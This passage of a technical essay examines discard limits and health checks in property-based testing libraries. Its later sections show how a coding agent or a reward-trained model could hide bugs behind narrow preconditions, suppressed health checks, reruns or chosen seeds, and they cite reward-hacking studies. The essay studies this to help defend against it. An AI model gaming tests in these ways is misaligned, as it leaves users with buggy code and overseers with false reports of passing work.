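| ScalaCheck under ScalaTest, with a multiple of 4 | 400 for 100 valid cases | 20% | "Exhausted" |
| fast-check | 100 × `maxSkipsPerRun` for 100 valid cases | 1 / (1 + `maxSkipsPerRun`) | the test fails |
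| Proptest | separate limits for redrawn values and whole test cases | depends on the kind of filter | the run aborts |

The same test can pass in one library and give up in another. At an acceptance rate of 45%, the sorted-list test would almost always finish within QuickCheck's discard limit, but only about 8% of the time within Hedgehog's.

Hedgehog's limit is also a fixed number. If a programmer asks Hedgehog for 1,000 tests and changes nothing else, the limit stays at 100 discards and the threshold rises from 50% to 91%. Asking for only ten tests lowers it to about 9%. QuickCheck's limit grows in proportion to the number of tests, so its threshold stays the same.

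Proptest, a Rust library, limits local and global rejections separately. By default it allows many local rejections but fairly few global ones, so a programmer who moves a condition from `prop_assume!` into a filter on one value gets a much higher limit. Each local filter also needs a short explanation, which Proptest uses to record where and why it rejected a value.

Whoever writes the test can change most of these limits. QuickCheck's *Index* lists `withDiscardRatio`, which sets the ratio for one property, and Hedgehog has a similar function, `withDiscards`. Tasty, a Haskell test runner, offers QuickCheck's ratio as an option. Suppose someone raises the ratio from 10 to 200 for the property about 13. The run can then discard up to 20,000 inputs. By the earlier estimate it needs to discard about 13,000, so it would almost certainly pass, with all 100 tests using the same number.

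Lowering the target number of valid cases can also let a run pass despite many discards. QuickCheck's `withNumTests 1` sets the target to one valid case and, at the usual ratio, allows ten discards. The run then passes if any of its first ten inputs is valid and the check succeeds on it. At an acceptance rate of 6.7%, there is an even chance that at least one of the ten is valid. That rate is not far below the usual 9%, but the pass now rests on one test case. Such settings can be reasonable, for example when each test is slow or valid inputs are naturally rare, but readers need to know the target and the limit to interpret "passed".

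fast-check has two settings for repeated inputs, and they treat the property about 13 in opposite ways. With `skipEqualValues`, it skips an input it has already tried and draws another, so the repeats count towards the limit. Only one valid case would remain, and the test would fail for want of 99 more. With `ignoreEqualValues`, it drops the repeats without replacing them. The documentation warns that a run of 100 with two repeats has only 98 effective runs, and a generator with very few values would leave far fewer.

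### Runners that count giving up as a pass

A discard limit helps only if someone notices that the run reached it. Large projects usually leave this to a test runner, which runs all the tests and reports the failures. Simon (2012) pointed out on a Haskell mailing list that the runner test-framework sometimes counted "Gave up!" as a pass. His example, which he admitted was contrived, was

```haskell
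testProperty "foo" $ \x -> x == 23 ==> True
```

He considered this a bug but said he had given up on getting it fixed. Another user in the same thread complained of the opposite behavior in a different runner, HTF, which marked such results as failures. This user wanted a test to fail only on an actual error.

It happened only sometimes because of how test-framework handles a property when QuickCheck gives up. Its module *Test.Framework.Providers.QuickCheck2* records the status "arguments exhausted", then fails the property if no valid tests ran and passes it otherwise. With a limit of 1,000 discards, the number 23 would come up at least once in more than 99.9% of runs, and typically about three times, so Simon's property would pass almost every time. A property with the condition x == 1000 would fail, since it never produces a valid case.

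This rule catches a precondition that rejects every input but misses one that rejects nearly every input, because a single valid case is enough to satisfy the rule, whatever the target. The rule is still in the source code from January 2026. The changelog on Hackage (2026), the Haskell package archive, dates the latest release to 5 January and lists no change in how the runner counts exhausted tests.

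QuickCheck does not count giving up as a success, and `isSuccess` returns true only for a completed run. But the usual command, `quickCheck`, prints the outcome without returning it, so a script that calls it continues normally after "Gave up!" and even after a failed property. To act on the outcome, the script has to call `quickCheckResult` and check the result.

fast-check is stricter about discards. fast-check's *Runners* lists too many precondition failures as one of the ways a run can fail, and its usual command, `assert`, then throws an error. It has no counterexample to show in that case, because no input failed the check.

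A fast-check test with a time limit, set through `interruptAfterTimeLimit`, can pass without completing the requested number of runs. If the time runs out after at least one success and before any failure, fast-check reports a success by default. With a slow generator and a strict precondition, the test may well reach the time limit before the skip limit, and one valid input is then enough for a pass, as in test-framework. Setting `markInterruptAsFailure` makes fast-check report these interrupted runs as failures.

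## Hypothesis's health check, stopping rule and "Unsatisfiable" error

Hypothesis limits discarded inputs with a health check and a stopping rule, rather than a single discard limit like QuickCheck's. Early in a run, the health check, `filter_too_much`, can fail the test if too few inputs are valid. After that, the stopping rule determines how long Hypothesis keeps looking for valid cases. If the search ends without finding any, Hypothesis raises `Unsatisfiable`. But a run that the stopping rule cuts short still passes if it found at least one valid case and no failure.

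### The filter_too_much health check

A health check is a warning that a test generates its inputs badly. By default Hypothesis raises it as an exception, so the test fails even though no input has failed the assertion. The `filter_too_much` check counts discards from both `assume()` and `.filter()`. Other health checks cover slow generation (`too_slow`) and oversized inputs (`data_too_large`).

Hypothesis counts discards from the first generated test case. The health check fires if Hypothesis reaches 50 discards before it has ten valid cases. Hypothesis stops counting at the tenth valid case, so later discards cannot trigger the check.

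One of these must happen within 59 test cases, because any 59 cases include either ten valid ones or 50 discards. The check therefore fires if at most nine of the first 59 cases are valid. If each case is valid with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that is

P(fires) = Σ C(59, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 9

where C(59, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 59 cases are valid. The last column of the table converts each acceptance rate into the chance that a single draw meets the condition when the condition is in a `.filter()`, which tries up to three times.

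| Acceptance rate | Chance that the health check fires | Equivalent chance per draw in a `.filter()` |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 93% | 3.5% |
| 16.7% (1/6) | 47% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 23% | 7.2% |
| 25% | 5% | 9.1% |

The formula from the previous section, N / (N + D), also gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%, since N is 10 and D is 50. With default settings, Hypothesis is therefore stricter than QuickCheck (9%) and much more lenient than Hedgehog (50%).

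The outcome is also less predictable than in QuickCheck, because it depends on only a few dozen test cases. A test with an acceptance rate of 20% fails the health check in almost a quarter of runs. On a programmer's own machine, where the inputs change from run to run, these failures will appear for no obvious reason. On a continuous integration (CI) server, which runs the tests automatically whenever the code changes, Hypothesis uses a hash of the test function as its random seed. According to the Hypothesis documentation, every run then tries the same inputs until someone changes the test or updates Python or Hypothesis. A borderline test may therefore pass there every time.

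Skewed inputs do not trigger the health check if enough of them are valid. Claessen and Hughes's sorted-list test accepts 45% of its inputs, and at that rate the check would fire in roughly one run in 800,000.

The check can't fire at all if the generator has too few values:

```python
@given(integers(0, 19))
def test_thirteen(n):
    assume(n == 13)
    assert n % 2 == 1
```

With only 20 values, Hypothesis gets 19 discards and one valid case, and the test passes without a warning. One valid case is enough for this property, but a test with any generator of up to 50 values also passes without a warning if at least one value is valid, since at most 49 can be discarded. The program might accept millions of other inputs that the generator never produces.

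### The stopping rule

At an acceptance rate of 1%, fewer than one run in a billion gets past the health check. The stopping rule therefore matters mainly for tests with the check switched off. It can also matter if valid inputs become rarer after the tenth valid case, when the health check has ended.

Until January 2026, Hypothesis gave up after ten attempts for each example requested, or 1,000 attempts by default. Version 6.151.3, released on 28 January, replaced this limit with a statistical test. According to its *Changelog*, Hypothesis now gives up only when it is 99% confident that less than 1% of test cases would pass the assumptions. The change was meant to make Hypothesis more tolerant of `assume()` calls that take a long time to satisfy. Version 6.151.4 adjusted the calculation a day later, and no release from then until 10 May 2026 changed it again.

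The simplest case is a run with no valid inputs so far. If 1% of test cases were valid, n cases in a row would all be discards with probability 0.99ⁿ. Hypothesis can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 99% confidence once that probability is at most 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2

So it stops after 459 attempts.

A run can go on for longer if it has found some valid cases. An exact binomial test calculates the probability of finding so few valid cases if the true rate were 1%. Under this test, a run with one valid case would stop at 662 attempts, one with two at 838 and one with ten at about 2,000. These numbers are approximate because Hypothesis may calculate the threshold slightly differently.

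The next table compares the old and new rules for a test that asks for 100 examples and has `filter_too_much` switched off.

| Acceptance rate | Typical run until January 2026 | Typical run since |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,000 attempts, about 100 valid | about 1,000 attempts, 100 valid |
| 5% | 1,000 attempts, 50 valid | 2,000 attempts, 100 valid |
| 2% | 1,000 attempts, 20 valid | 5,000 attempts, 100 valid |
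| 1% | 1,000 attempts, 10 valid | 10,000 attempts, 100 valid |
| 0.1% | 1,000 attempts, 1 valid | 459 or 662 attempts, 0 or 1 valid |

When 1% of inputs are valid, the old rule ended nearly every run with about ten valid cases and a pass. Under the new rule, most runs reach the full 100 but take ten times as long. A few still stop early. About 1% reach 459 attempts with no valid cases, and another 0.6%, by binomial calculation, reach 662 attempts with only one. Some more stop later, because Hypothesis repeats the check and each repeat is another chance for a run to fall below the threshold. The 99% confidence therefore applies to each check, not to the whole run.

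The new rule stops sooner when preconditions are very strict. Suppose one input in a thousand is valid and a programmer raises `max_examples` from 100 to 10,000 to compensate. The old rule would allow 100,000 attempts, enough to find about 100 valid cases. The new threshold does not depend on `max_examples`, so about 87% of runs would end by attempt 662 with at most one valid case.

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. The short answer in the Hypothesis guide to how often a test runs is exactly `max_examples` times. The exceptions it lists include small search spaces, retries after discards and failing tests, but not runs where Hypothesis gives up. A reader would reasonably assume that a passing test had either completed 100 valid cases or tried every input.

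Related libraries use different limits. The source code in Docs.rs' *hegeltest 0.14.0*, a Rust library built on Hypothesis, still has the cut-off of ten attempts per requested case. Its version of `filter_too_much` fires only if a run reaches 200 discards without a valid case. With an acceptance rate of 1%, that happens in 13% of runs. The other 87% continue to about 1,000 attempts and find around ten valid cases, with no checks disabled.

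### When Hypothesis raises Unsatisfiable

After the search ends, Hypothesis first looks for failures. If there are none, it looks at the number of valid cases. Leaving out the text of the message, the code in Hypothesis is

```python
if runner.valid_examples == 0:
    raise Unsatisfiable(...)
```

If many cases failed a condition, the error message gives their number and suggests a less strict filter or a better generator. For example, replacing a filter that keeps only positive integers with `integers(min_value=1)` avoids the discards. The message can also report that inputs were too large to finish generating.

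Suppressing the health checks does not prevent an `Unsatisfiable` error. Hopper (2022), in *HealthCheck/Unsatisfiable errors with newer version*, described a test that generated arrays of 514 different numbers. It had worked in an older version of Hypothesis but failed a health check after an upgrade. Hopper suppressed every health check to see whether the test would run, and got an `Unsatisfiable` error instead. The test contained no `assume()` or `.filter()` of its own, so the error must have come from generating the arrays.

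A single valid case is enough to avoid the `Unsatisfiable` error. If one input in a thousand is valid, 63% of runs under the new stopping rule find no valid case in 459 attempts and raise the error. The remaining 37% pass unless a valid case fails the test, and most of the passing runs test only one valid case.

Hypothesis used to require more valid cases. A setting called `min_satisfying_examples` specified the minimum for a run, and Hypothesis treated anything less as an error. MacIver (2015), the creator of Hypothesis, gave the default as 5 in *Notes on Hypothesis performance tuning*. MacIver considered this already quite low and suggested trying to make the test faster before lowering it. The 2016 Hypothesis article *how many tests* mentions lowering the minimum as one way to get rid of the error, but recommends finding the cause instead, since a test that can't reach five valid cases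 is probably not benefiting much from Hypothesis.

In 2016, a run could make 1,000 attempts by default. If one input in a thousand was valid, 99.6% of runs would have found fewer than the minimum of five valid cases. Only 37% would have failed if the minimum had been one.

The list of settings no longer includes `min_satisfying_examples`. The health check may have made it seem redundant, since a test now needs ten valid cases before its 50th discard. The health check existed by version 3.6.1. Hypothesis's own tests from that version, copied in Debian's *test_health_checks.py*, check that it fires when a filter rejects everything or nearly everything. But if a programmer turns off `filter_too_much` today, a test needs only one valid case, whereas the old setting would have required five.

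In one situation a test can even pass with no valid cases, although it uses `assume()` correctly:

```python
@settings(phases=["explicit"])
@given(n=integers())
@example(n=3)
def test_even_square(n):
    assume(n % 2 == 0)
    assert n * n % 4 == 0
```

In this test, the `phases` setting limits the run to inputs listed with `@example`. The only one is 3, which `assume()` rejects and Hypothesis skips without a warning. Hypothesis counts valid cases only after it has generated some inputs. Since it generates none here, it raises no error, and the test passes without checking anything.

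Programmers can add `.xfail()` to an input listed with `@example` to state that the test should fail on it. The documentation recommends this for confirming that a test can fail. But `assume()` discards an input by raising an exception, and by default `.xfail()` accepts any exception as the expected failure. In the test above, `@example(n=3).xfail()` would therefore appear to confirm that the test can fail, even though the assertion never ran. Specifying `AssertionError` as the expected failure doesn't solve the problem, because Hypothesis then skips the input as an ordinary discard.

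### Switching off the health check

It takes one line to suppress `filter_too_much` for a test:

```python
@settings(suppress_health_check=["filter_too_much"])
```

The Hypothesis documentation describes health checks as "proactive warnings, not correctness errors", except for two checks on how a test is set up, where suppressing them could make the test unsound. It classes `filter_too_much` as a performance warning and encourages programmers to suppress such warnings if they judge the problem harmless or not worth fixing. It also states that performance problems may make testing less rigorous than the programmer expects.

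An earlier version of Hypothesis's *Health checks* documentation described the checks as warnings about things that might appear to work but would make Hypothesis work incorrectly or perform badly. Since version 6.136.8, released in August 2025, the messages and documentation have made clear that health checks are not correctness errors.

There is a good case for the more relaxed view. Hypothesis replaces discarded inputs, so a high discard rate mostly makes the test slower. A failure on a valid input is as real as one found with a better generator. At an acceptance rate of 1/6, the health check also fires in about half of all runs, even though 100 valid cases take only about 600 attempts. If each attempt takes a millisecond, rewriting the generator to save half a second may not be worth a programmer's time. The new stopping rule strengthens this case, because a test with an acceptance rate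 of 3% now usually gets its 100 valid cases instead of about 30.

Hypothesis's health check treats discards as a speed problem, but they also skew the remaining inputs, as in the sorted-list test. The check doesn't measure this skew, but a strict precondition is a common cause of it, and rewriting the generator would often fix both the slowness and the skew.

The bigger difficulty is that the advice relies on someone's judgement. A programmer who wants to find bugs has a reason to look at the inputs before suppressing the warning. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests gets the same reward whether or not it looks. Suppressing the check takes one line, while building a generator for valid search trees may take many lines and several attempts. The error message may even include the setting that disables the check, as it does for a different health check in a log of *annotator/test/test_model.py::test_constants_are_atoms*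 from PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python.

That log also shows how a test behaves once `filter_too_much` is off. The test was set to run 500 examples. After 1.04 seconds of generating inputs, Hypothesis had 7 valid cases and 186 invalid ones, an acceptance rate of 3.6%. With the check on, the run would have ended at the 50th discard, but it continued until `too_slow` stopped it. At the same rate and speed, getting 500 valid cases would have taken about 14,000 attempts and more than a minute of generation. Under the old stopping rule, the run would have ended after 5,000 attempts with about 180 valid cases.

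`too_slow` is a poor substitute because it depends on the generator's speed, not on how many inputs are valid. A test that discards 96% of its inputs quickly enough won't trigger it. Hypothesis also suppresses `too_slow` by default on CI servers. Suppressing `filter_too_much` in a test's own settings turns `too_slow` back on for that test on CI, because the test's list of suppressed checks replaces the default list instead of adding to it.

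A suppressed health check is easier to spot than a precondition that hides a bug, because a text search finds every use of `suppress_health_check`. The search has to cover the whole project. A settings profile in another file can suppress a health check for every test that doesn't set its own list, and the test's own code won't show it.

Existing data could show how often people suppress `filter_too_much` and how many valid cases their tests then get. The Hypothesis Corpus, which the Hypothesis project released in April 2026, contains 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories. It includes each test's settings and records whether each test case passed, failed or was filtered out.

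### Reading the statistics report

With pytest, the option `--hypothesis-show-statistics` prints the statistics report for each test. The sample report in the Hypothesis documentation, for the test with the even-integer filter, counts 100 passing cases and 32 invalid ones, so the acceptance rate is 100/132, or 76%. It also lists how often certain events occurred:

| Event | Share of all 132 test cases |
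|---|---|
| The filter rejected a value and Hypothesis drew another | 54.55% |
| The filter ran out of tries and Hypothesis discarded the case | 24.24% |
| The integer left a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 31.06% |
| The integer left a remainder of 0 | 28.79% |
| The integer left a remainder of 1 | 15.91% |

The last line of the report shows why the run ended, in this case because it reached `max_examples`. Hypothesis's guide to advanced features, an older manual, describes this as the ideal reason. Any other reason may mean that the test ran on fewer valid cases than requested.

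Since January 2026 that line has become less useful for spotting discards. If a test had an acceptance rate of 2% and the health check was off, the old rule would have stopped it after 1,000 attempts, with about 20 passing examples and a different reason on the last line. Today the same test would usually finish with 100 passing examples and about 4,900 invalid ones, and the last line would give `max_examples` as the reason, as in the report above. The test is better than before, but only the number of invalid examples now shows that anything is unusual.

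The three remainders come from a call to `event()`, which records a label for each test case, much as `collect` does in QuickCheck. For the sorted-list test, a programmer could record the length:

```python
@given(x=integers(), xs=lists(integers()))
def test_insert(x, xs):
    assume(xs == sorted(xs))
    event(f"length {len(xs)}")
    result = insert(x, xs)
    assert result == sorted(result)
```

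The report would then show how many of the lists were empty or had only one element. Hypothesis calculates the percentages out of all test cases, including discards. In the sample report, the shares of the three remainders add up to only 76% because the discarded cases never reached `event()`. If the acceptance rate were 10%, an event that occurred in every valid case would appear as 10%. Dividing each percentage by the acceptance rate gives the share of valid cases. For example, 15.91% becomes 21%, or 21 of the 100 valid cases.

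The report does not show which `assume()` call caused most of the discards if a test has several. A separate feature, observability, writes out detailed data on each test case for other programs to analyse. In February 2024, Hypothesis 6.97.5 added to this data the number of times each `assume()` condition was satisfied, so that those programs could use it in warnings. The data would reveal a condition that was never true even if the test passed, which can happen when the `assume()` is in a branch that few inputs reach.

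## Whether an optimiser can pass while staying under the limits

An optimiser here is any process that keeps changing a test, or choosing among tests, until one passes, such as a coding agent repairing its own test, a training run that rewards passing, or a programmer in a hurry. It could pass while staying under a discard limit because the limit depends on how many inputs a precondition rejects, not on which ones. If the precondition excludes only the inputs that expose a bug, the test can pass with very few discards.

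### The chance of missing a bug

Let D be the distribution from which the generator draws inputs, with all probabilities taken under D. Let A be the set of inputs that the precondition accepts, so the acceptance rate p is Pr(A). Let B be the set of failing inputs, on which the check would fail if it ran. One valid test case exposes the bug with probability

Pr(B | A) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(A)

and N independent valid cases all miss it with probability

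(1 − Pr(B | A))ᴺ

The number of discards does not appear in this formula. A precondition changes the result only by making failing inputs more or less common among the valid ones.

Suppose a function `paginate` splits a list of records into pages of 50, but a bug makes it drop the last page when that page is full. The bug therefore appears whenever the number of records, n, is a multiple of 50.

```python
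@given(n=integers(1, 10_000))
def test_pages(n):
    assume(n % 50 != 0)
    pages = paginate(range(n), size=50)
    assert sum(len(page) for page in pages) == n
```

Suppose n is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10,000, so that 2% of inputs fail. Without the `assume` line, 100 test cases find the bug with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With the line, the test discards about two inputs while generating 100 valid ones, which is well below all the default limits described earlier. The test now can't find the bug, however many cases it runs.

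Other preconditions on the same test give very different results. The figures below follow from the formula, and those in the last column from the previous section's calculation for Hypothesis's health check.

| Precondition | Acceptance rate | Share of valid inputs that fail | Chance of finding the bug in 100 valid cases | Does the health check fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 2% | 87% | no |
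| `n % 50 != 1` | 98% | 2.04% | 87% | almost never |
| `n % 50 != 0` | 98% | 0% | 0% | almost never |
| `n % 2 == 0` | 50% | 4% | 98% | almost never |
| `n % 10 == 0` | 10% | 20% | almost 100% | in 93% of runs |
| `n < 50` | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | almost always |

The second and third rows have the same acceptance rate, but only one of the tests can find the bug. The health check usually rejects `n % 10 == 0`, the test that is best at finding the bug, because that test discards nine inputs in ten. The check also rejects `n < 50`, a much cruder way of hiding the bug.

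A precondition can hide a bug that affects far more than 2% of inputs. If a program fails on a share b of its inputs, a precondition that removes exactly those inputs leaves an acceptance rate of 1 − b. If the program is wrong on three quarters of its inputs, the acceptance rate is 25%, and such a test passes the health check in 95% of runs.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent and that D stays the same throughout the run. But QuickCheck generates larger inputs as a run goes on, and Hypothesis favours some values over others, including powers of 2, which it has generated more often since January 2026. The 87% is therefore approximate, but the zero is exact because no distribution can produce a valid failing input if none exists.

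An optimiser can learn the failing inputs from the failure reports. Without the precondition, Hypothesis would typically report n = 50, the smallest failing value. An agent that took this for a false alarm might add `assume(n != 50)`, and Hypothesis would then report n = 100. After two or three reports, the pattern is easy to spot. Even if a bug follows no simple pattern, a precondition that runs the program can discard every input that produces a wrong answer, as in the division example.

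### Checks that cover only the start of a run

Hypothesis's health check ends at the tenth valid case, and the version in hegeltest (on Docs.rs) ends at the first. Suppose a precondition accepts only the empty list, and 5% of the generated lists are empty. The hegeltest check fires only if the first 200 lists are all non-empty, which happens in about one run in 28,500 (0.95²⁰⁰). The other runs make about 1,000 attempts and pass, having tested only the empty list.

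The acceptance rate can also fall during a run. For example, a test might register user names and assume that each name is not already taken. If the database keeps its contents between test cases, free names become scarce. If they run out after the tenth valid case, Hypothesis would continue to about 2,000 attempts in total and then report a pass on ten cases. Ten cases have only an 18% chance of finding a bug that 2% of valid cases trigger.

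An optimiser could produce the same effect on purpose by adding a counter that tightens the precondition after the tenth case. Hypothesis has an error for unreliable assumptions, but it is raised when a failing input no longer meets the precondition on replay, so a test that never fails doesn't trigger it.

A short trial run has a similar weakness. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (Bauer, Glock and Pinzger, 2026) describes EvoSuite-PBT, a tool that writes property-based tests for Java methods. It uses the condition for following each path through a method as a precondition, then runs each property for ten tries and drops those that fail. In an evaluation on 11 Java projects, 358 of the surviving properties were run again with 200 tries, and 25 failed. Most of the 25 failed because their filters rejected too many inputs, which the ten tries had not revealed.

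### Passing by running the test again

If a single run passes with probability s, at least one of k independent runs passes with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

and the first pass takes 1/s runs on average. This applies to tests that could find a bug and also to tests that are close to a discard limit. The table gives one example of each. In the first, the `paginate` test has no precondition and misses the bug in 13% of runs. In the second, the program is correct, but the test has an acceptance rate of 10% and gets past Hypothesis's health check in only 7% of runs.

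| Runs | At least one run misses the 2% bug | At least one run gets past the health check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 5 | 51% | 30% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 20 | 94% | 77% |

An agent that may rerun a test and report only the final result therefore has a good chance of a pass within ten runs, without changing any code. The danger comes from keeping the best result. If a failure in any run counted as a failure, the same ten runs would find the 2% bug almost every time.

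Hypothesis partly protects against this by saving failing inputs and trying them first in the next run, so rerunning the test on the same machine would normally fail again at once. But the saved inputs are in a local directory that its documentation recommends leaving out of version control, so other machines don't have them. Saving inputs also doesn't help with a failed health check, because no input failed the assertion.

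On a CI server, where an unchanged test gets the same inputs on every run, an agent can get new inputs by editing the test, which it may be doing anyway.

A programmer can also fix the inputs with the `@seed` decorator, which, according to the Hypothesis source code, turns off the database of saved failures for that test. An agent could try ten seeds and keep one that passes, and later runs would repeat the same inputs. The decorator would not look suspicious, because programmers use `@seed` to reproduce failures, and since March 2026 Hypothesis has printed a suitable `@seed` line when shrinking takes more than five minutes.

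### Restrictions inside the generator

The `paginate` test can exclude multiples of 50 with even fewer discards. If the condition moves from `assume()` to a filter on n, which gets three tries, Hypothesis discards only about one test case in 125,000 (0.02³). A generator can avoid discards altogether by choosing a number of full pages and a remainder from 1 to 49:

```python
builds(lambda full, rest: 50 * full + rest,
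       integers(0, 199), integers(1, 49))
```

This generator produces every number from 1 to 10,000 that is not a multiple of 50. Its acceptance rate is 100%, so it cannot exceed any discard limit. In terms of the model, the restriction has moved from A to D, and Pr(B | A) is still zero.

LaFontaine, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *We've Got You Covered* that QuickCheck and similar libraries can report how many inputs fail a precondition, but give no comparable feedback about valid inputs that a generator can never produce. In one of their examples, a generator meant to produce nonempty lists of even numbers returns only `[0]` or `[2]`. Every output is valid, but the generator misses nearly all of the intended inputs.

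But moving a condition into the generator is often good practice. *Teralizer* (2025) describes a tool that turns ordinary unit tests into property-based ones. For the condition that x lies between 0 and 1,000, the tool's simpler version generates any integer and filters the results. The improved version gives the generator the two bounds, so fewer inputs are rejected and the test reliably tries 0, 1, 999 and 1,000, where off-by-one errors are likely. A reviewer who saw only that the discards had disappeared could not tell this change from the one to the `paginate` test.

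### The case for discard limits

It may be unfair to judge discard limits against an optimiser, since library developers designed them for programmers who want their tests to work. Their common problem is an accident, such as a generator that never produces the one field a precondition requires. The message "0 valid cases" suits these programmers because they want to know about the mistake.

The limits also make cheating harder. The simplest vacuous test, `assume(False)`, does not pass in an ordinary run of Hypothesis, QuickCheck or fast-check. The next simplest, such as `n < 50`, usually fails too. To pass, an optimiser has to find a condition that rejects the failing inputs but keeps enough of the others, or use an early return, a narrower generator or a suppressed health check. A reviewer can find any of these in the code.

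This benefit is real but modest. An optimiser can easily find a narrow condition from the failure reports, and it can write a precondition that calls the program without knowing anything about the bug. A limit mostly changes the form that a vacuous test takes. Some of the other forms are harder to notice than `assume(False)`, so relying on limits could make a project's vacuous tests harder to find.

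A stricter limit might seem to be the answer. But to stop the `paginate` precondition, the limit would have to reject tests with an acceptance rate of 98%. Even a limit that ended the run at the second discard would not do this reliably. The run passes if there are no discards or one discard before the 100th valid case, which has probability

0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40%

The strictest limit ends the run at the first discard, as QuickCheck does with a ratio of 0. The test then passes with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. Without the precondition, the test would have the same chance of missing the bug, because every discarded input is one that would have failed. This limit therefore stops the precondition from hiding the bug, but it also prevents any test from using a precondition to exclude invalid inputs.

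A stricter limit would reject many sound tests long before it caught the precondition that hides the bug. A limit strict enough to catch a 2% discard rate would also reject any test that draws an integer and assumes it is even, because half of all integers are odd. LaFontaine and colleagues mention a function that expects valid binary search trees with at least three elements. A test of that function would discard about 95% of the trees from a default generator. Both preconditions state what the program requires, but they accept a far smaller share of inputs than the one that hides the bug.

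Bauer and colleagues' tool generated 5,142 properties on a benchmark of arithmetic methods. The ten-try check removed 1,046 of them, mostly because filters rejected too many inputs. The preconditions came from actual paths through the code, so the check was removing properties that weren't meant to hide anything.

Some of the most useful tests have very strict preconditions. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a bank account that should refuse any withdrawal greater than the balance. If a programmer writes "greater than or equal to" by mistake, the program goes wrong only when the withdrawal equals the balance. Their tool creates a separate property for that case, with the precondition that the two are equal. Two random amounts are hardly ever equal, so a strict limit on discards could rule out the property that would catch the mistake.

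The usual advice is to replace such a precondition with a generator that produces only valid inputs. This works for the bank account, where the generator can draw one number and use it twice, but not for every precondition. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some conditions are quick to check but have no efficient generator that can produce every valid input. For these, a tester has to accept many discards, a slow generator or a generator that leaves out some valid inputs. A strict limit rules out many discards and pushes testers towards the incomplete generator, because the inputs it leaves out don't count as discards.

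### Intent and selection

An agent can hide a bug behind a precondition without meaning to deceive. Agentic-PBT, the tool that revises its tests after false alarms, is meant to find bugs, but it is prompted to prefer a generator that misses some valid inputs to one that produces invalid ones. This is reasonable because false alarms are common. Naziri and colleagues report that its developers reviewed 50 of the likely bugs it had flagged and judged only 28 to be real.

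The same advice appears in a prompt in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026), with the note that "90% is good enough" for covering the valid inputs. The missing 10% could include every input that triggers a bug affecting 2% of valid inputs. An agent that revises its test after each failure leaves out the inputs that failed. If it left out inputs at random, most of the failing ones would remain and the gap would hardly matter.

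*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), which introduced Agentic-PBT, includes a prompt instruction for the agent to confirm that a passing test is meaningful. The prompt gives a test with only trivial inputs as a bad example. The `paginate` test would probably satisfy this instruction because it tries a hundred varied numbers and checks a sensible property on each.

Training can favour narrow preconditions even if the model never reacts to a particular failure. Suppose 5% of the tests a model writes happen to exclude multiples of 50, perhaps because it misread the specification, and the rest have no precondition. The program has the bug and nobody fixes it. The narrow tests always pass, while the others pass 13% of the time. The share of narrow tests among those that pass is

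0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.133) ≈ 28%

If the model learned to write the two kinds in this new proportion, a second round of selection would raise the share to 75% and a third to 96%. Real training does not copy proportions this exactly, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

Each round multiplies the odds of a narrow test by 1/0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 7.5. With 200 test cases instead of 100, the multiplier would be about 57. Running more cases therefore strengthens the selection for preconditions that weaken the test. The effect disappears if the model repairs the program, because narrow and broad tests then pass every time. Selection for narrow preconditions should be strongest when bugs are easy to detect but hard to fix.

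Researchers who train models to write formal specifications have designed rewards to discourage vacuous passes. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets its specification. If the specification has the precondition "false", it is vacuously true and the proof always succeeds. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that such a specification can score higher than a serious attempt that fails verification, and that a model may learn to prefer it, so SpecRL gives it a reward of zero. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that its model exploited the verifier by writing weak specifications. It added a reward for preconditions at least as broad as those in a reference specification.

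These measures apply to the finished specification, so they work regardless of why the model wrote it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) doesn't let the model change the specification at all. It also audits the submitted code instead of the model's reasoning, on the grounds that penalising reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide it. For a property-based test, the equivalent would be to examine which inputs the precondition excludes.

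### Experiments on optimising against a checker

There appears to be no published experiment that trains or rewards a model for passing property-based tests under a discard limit and measures whether its preconditions become narrower. It is mathematically possible for an optimiser to stay under the limits, but the available experiments give only indirect evidence of how often one would do so.

EvoSuite-PBT has the closest set-up, since it keeps only properties that stay within jqwik's limit on rejected inputs. But it makes one selection, without using the result to guide another. It also can't choose a convenient precondition, because each one comes from the code. Mo and colleagues use an optimiser, but it searches for inputs that satisfy the preconditions, so it works against vacuous passes.

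The closest training experiment is about access policies rather than software tests. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation. They trained the model with flawed scoring methods and tracked the true score alongside.

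One flawed method checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features did not lower the score, and the model learned to add unnecessary ones. In one case it named eight features where three would have been enough. Its score under the flawed method reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In all ten replication runs, the true score ended below that of a model trained on exact scores. The shortfall varied in size but exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs.

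A discard limit has a comparable gap, because excluding the failing inputs uses up almost none of the allowed discards. But not every gap led to cheating in this experiment: scoring methods that still ranked the explanations in roughly the right order did no harm. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a model exploits a flaw only if it can reach the behaviour that the flaw rewards. If a model never wrote an unjustified precondition, training would have none to reinforce, though the starting rate may not need to be high. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning amplified cheating that had appeared in only about 1.2% of the earlier training demonstrations.

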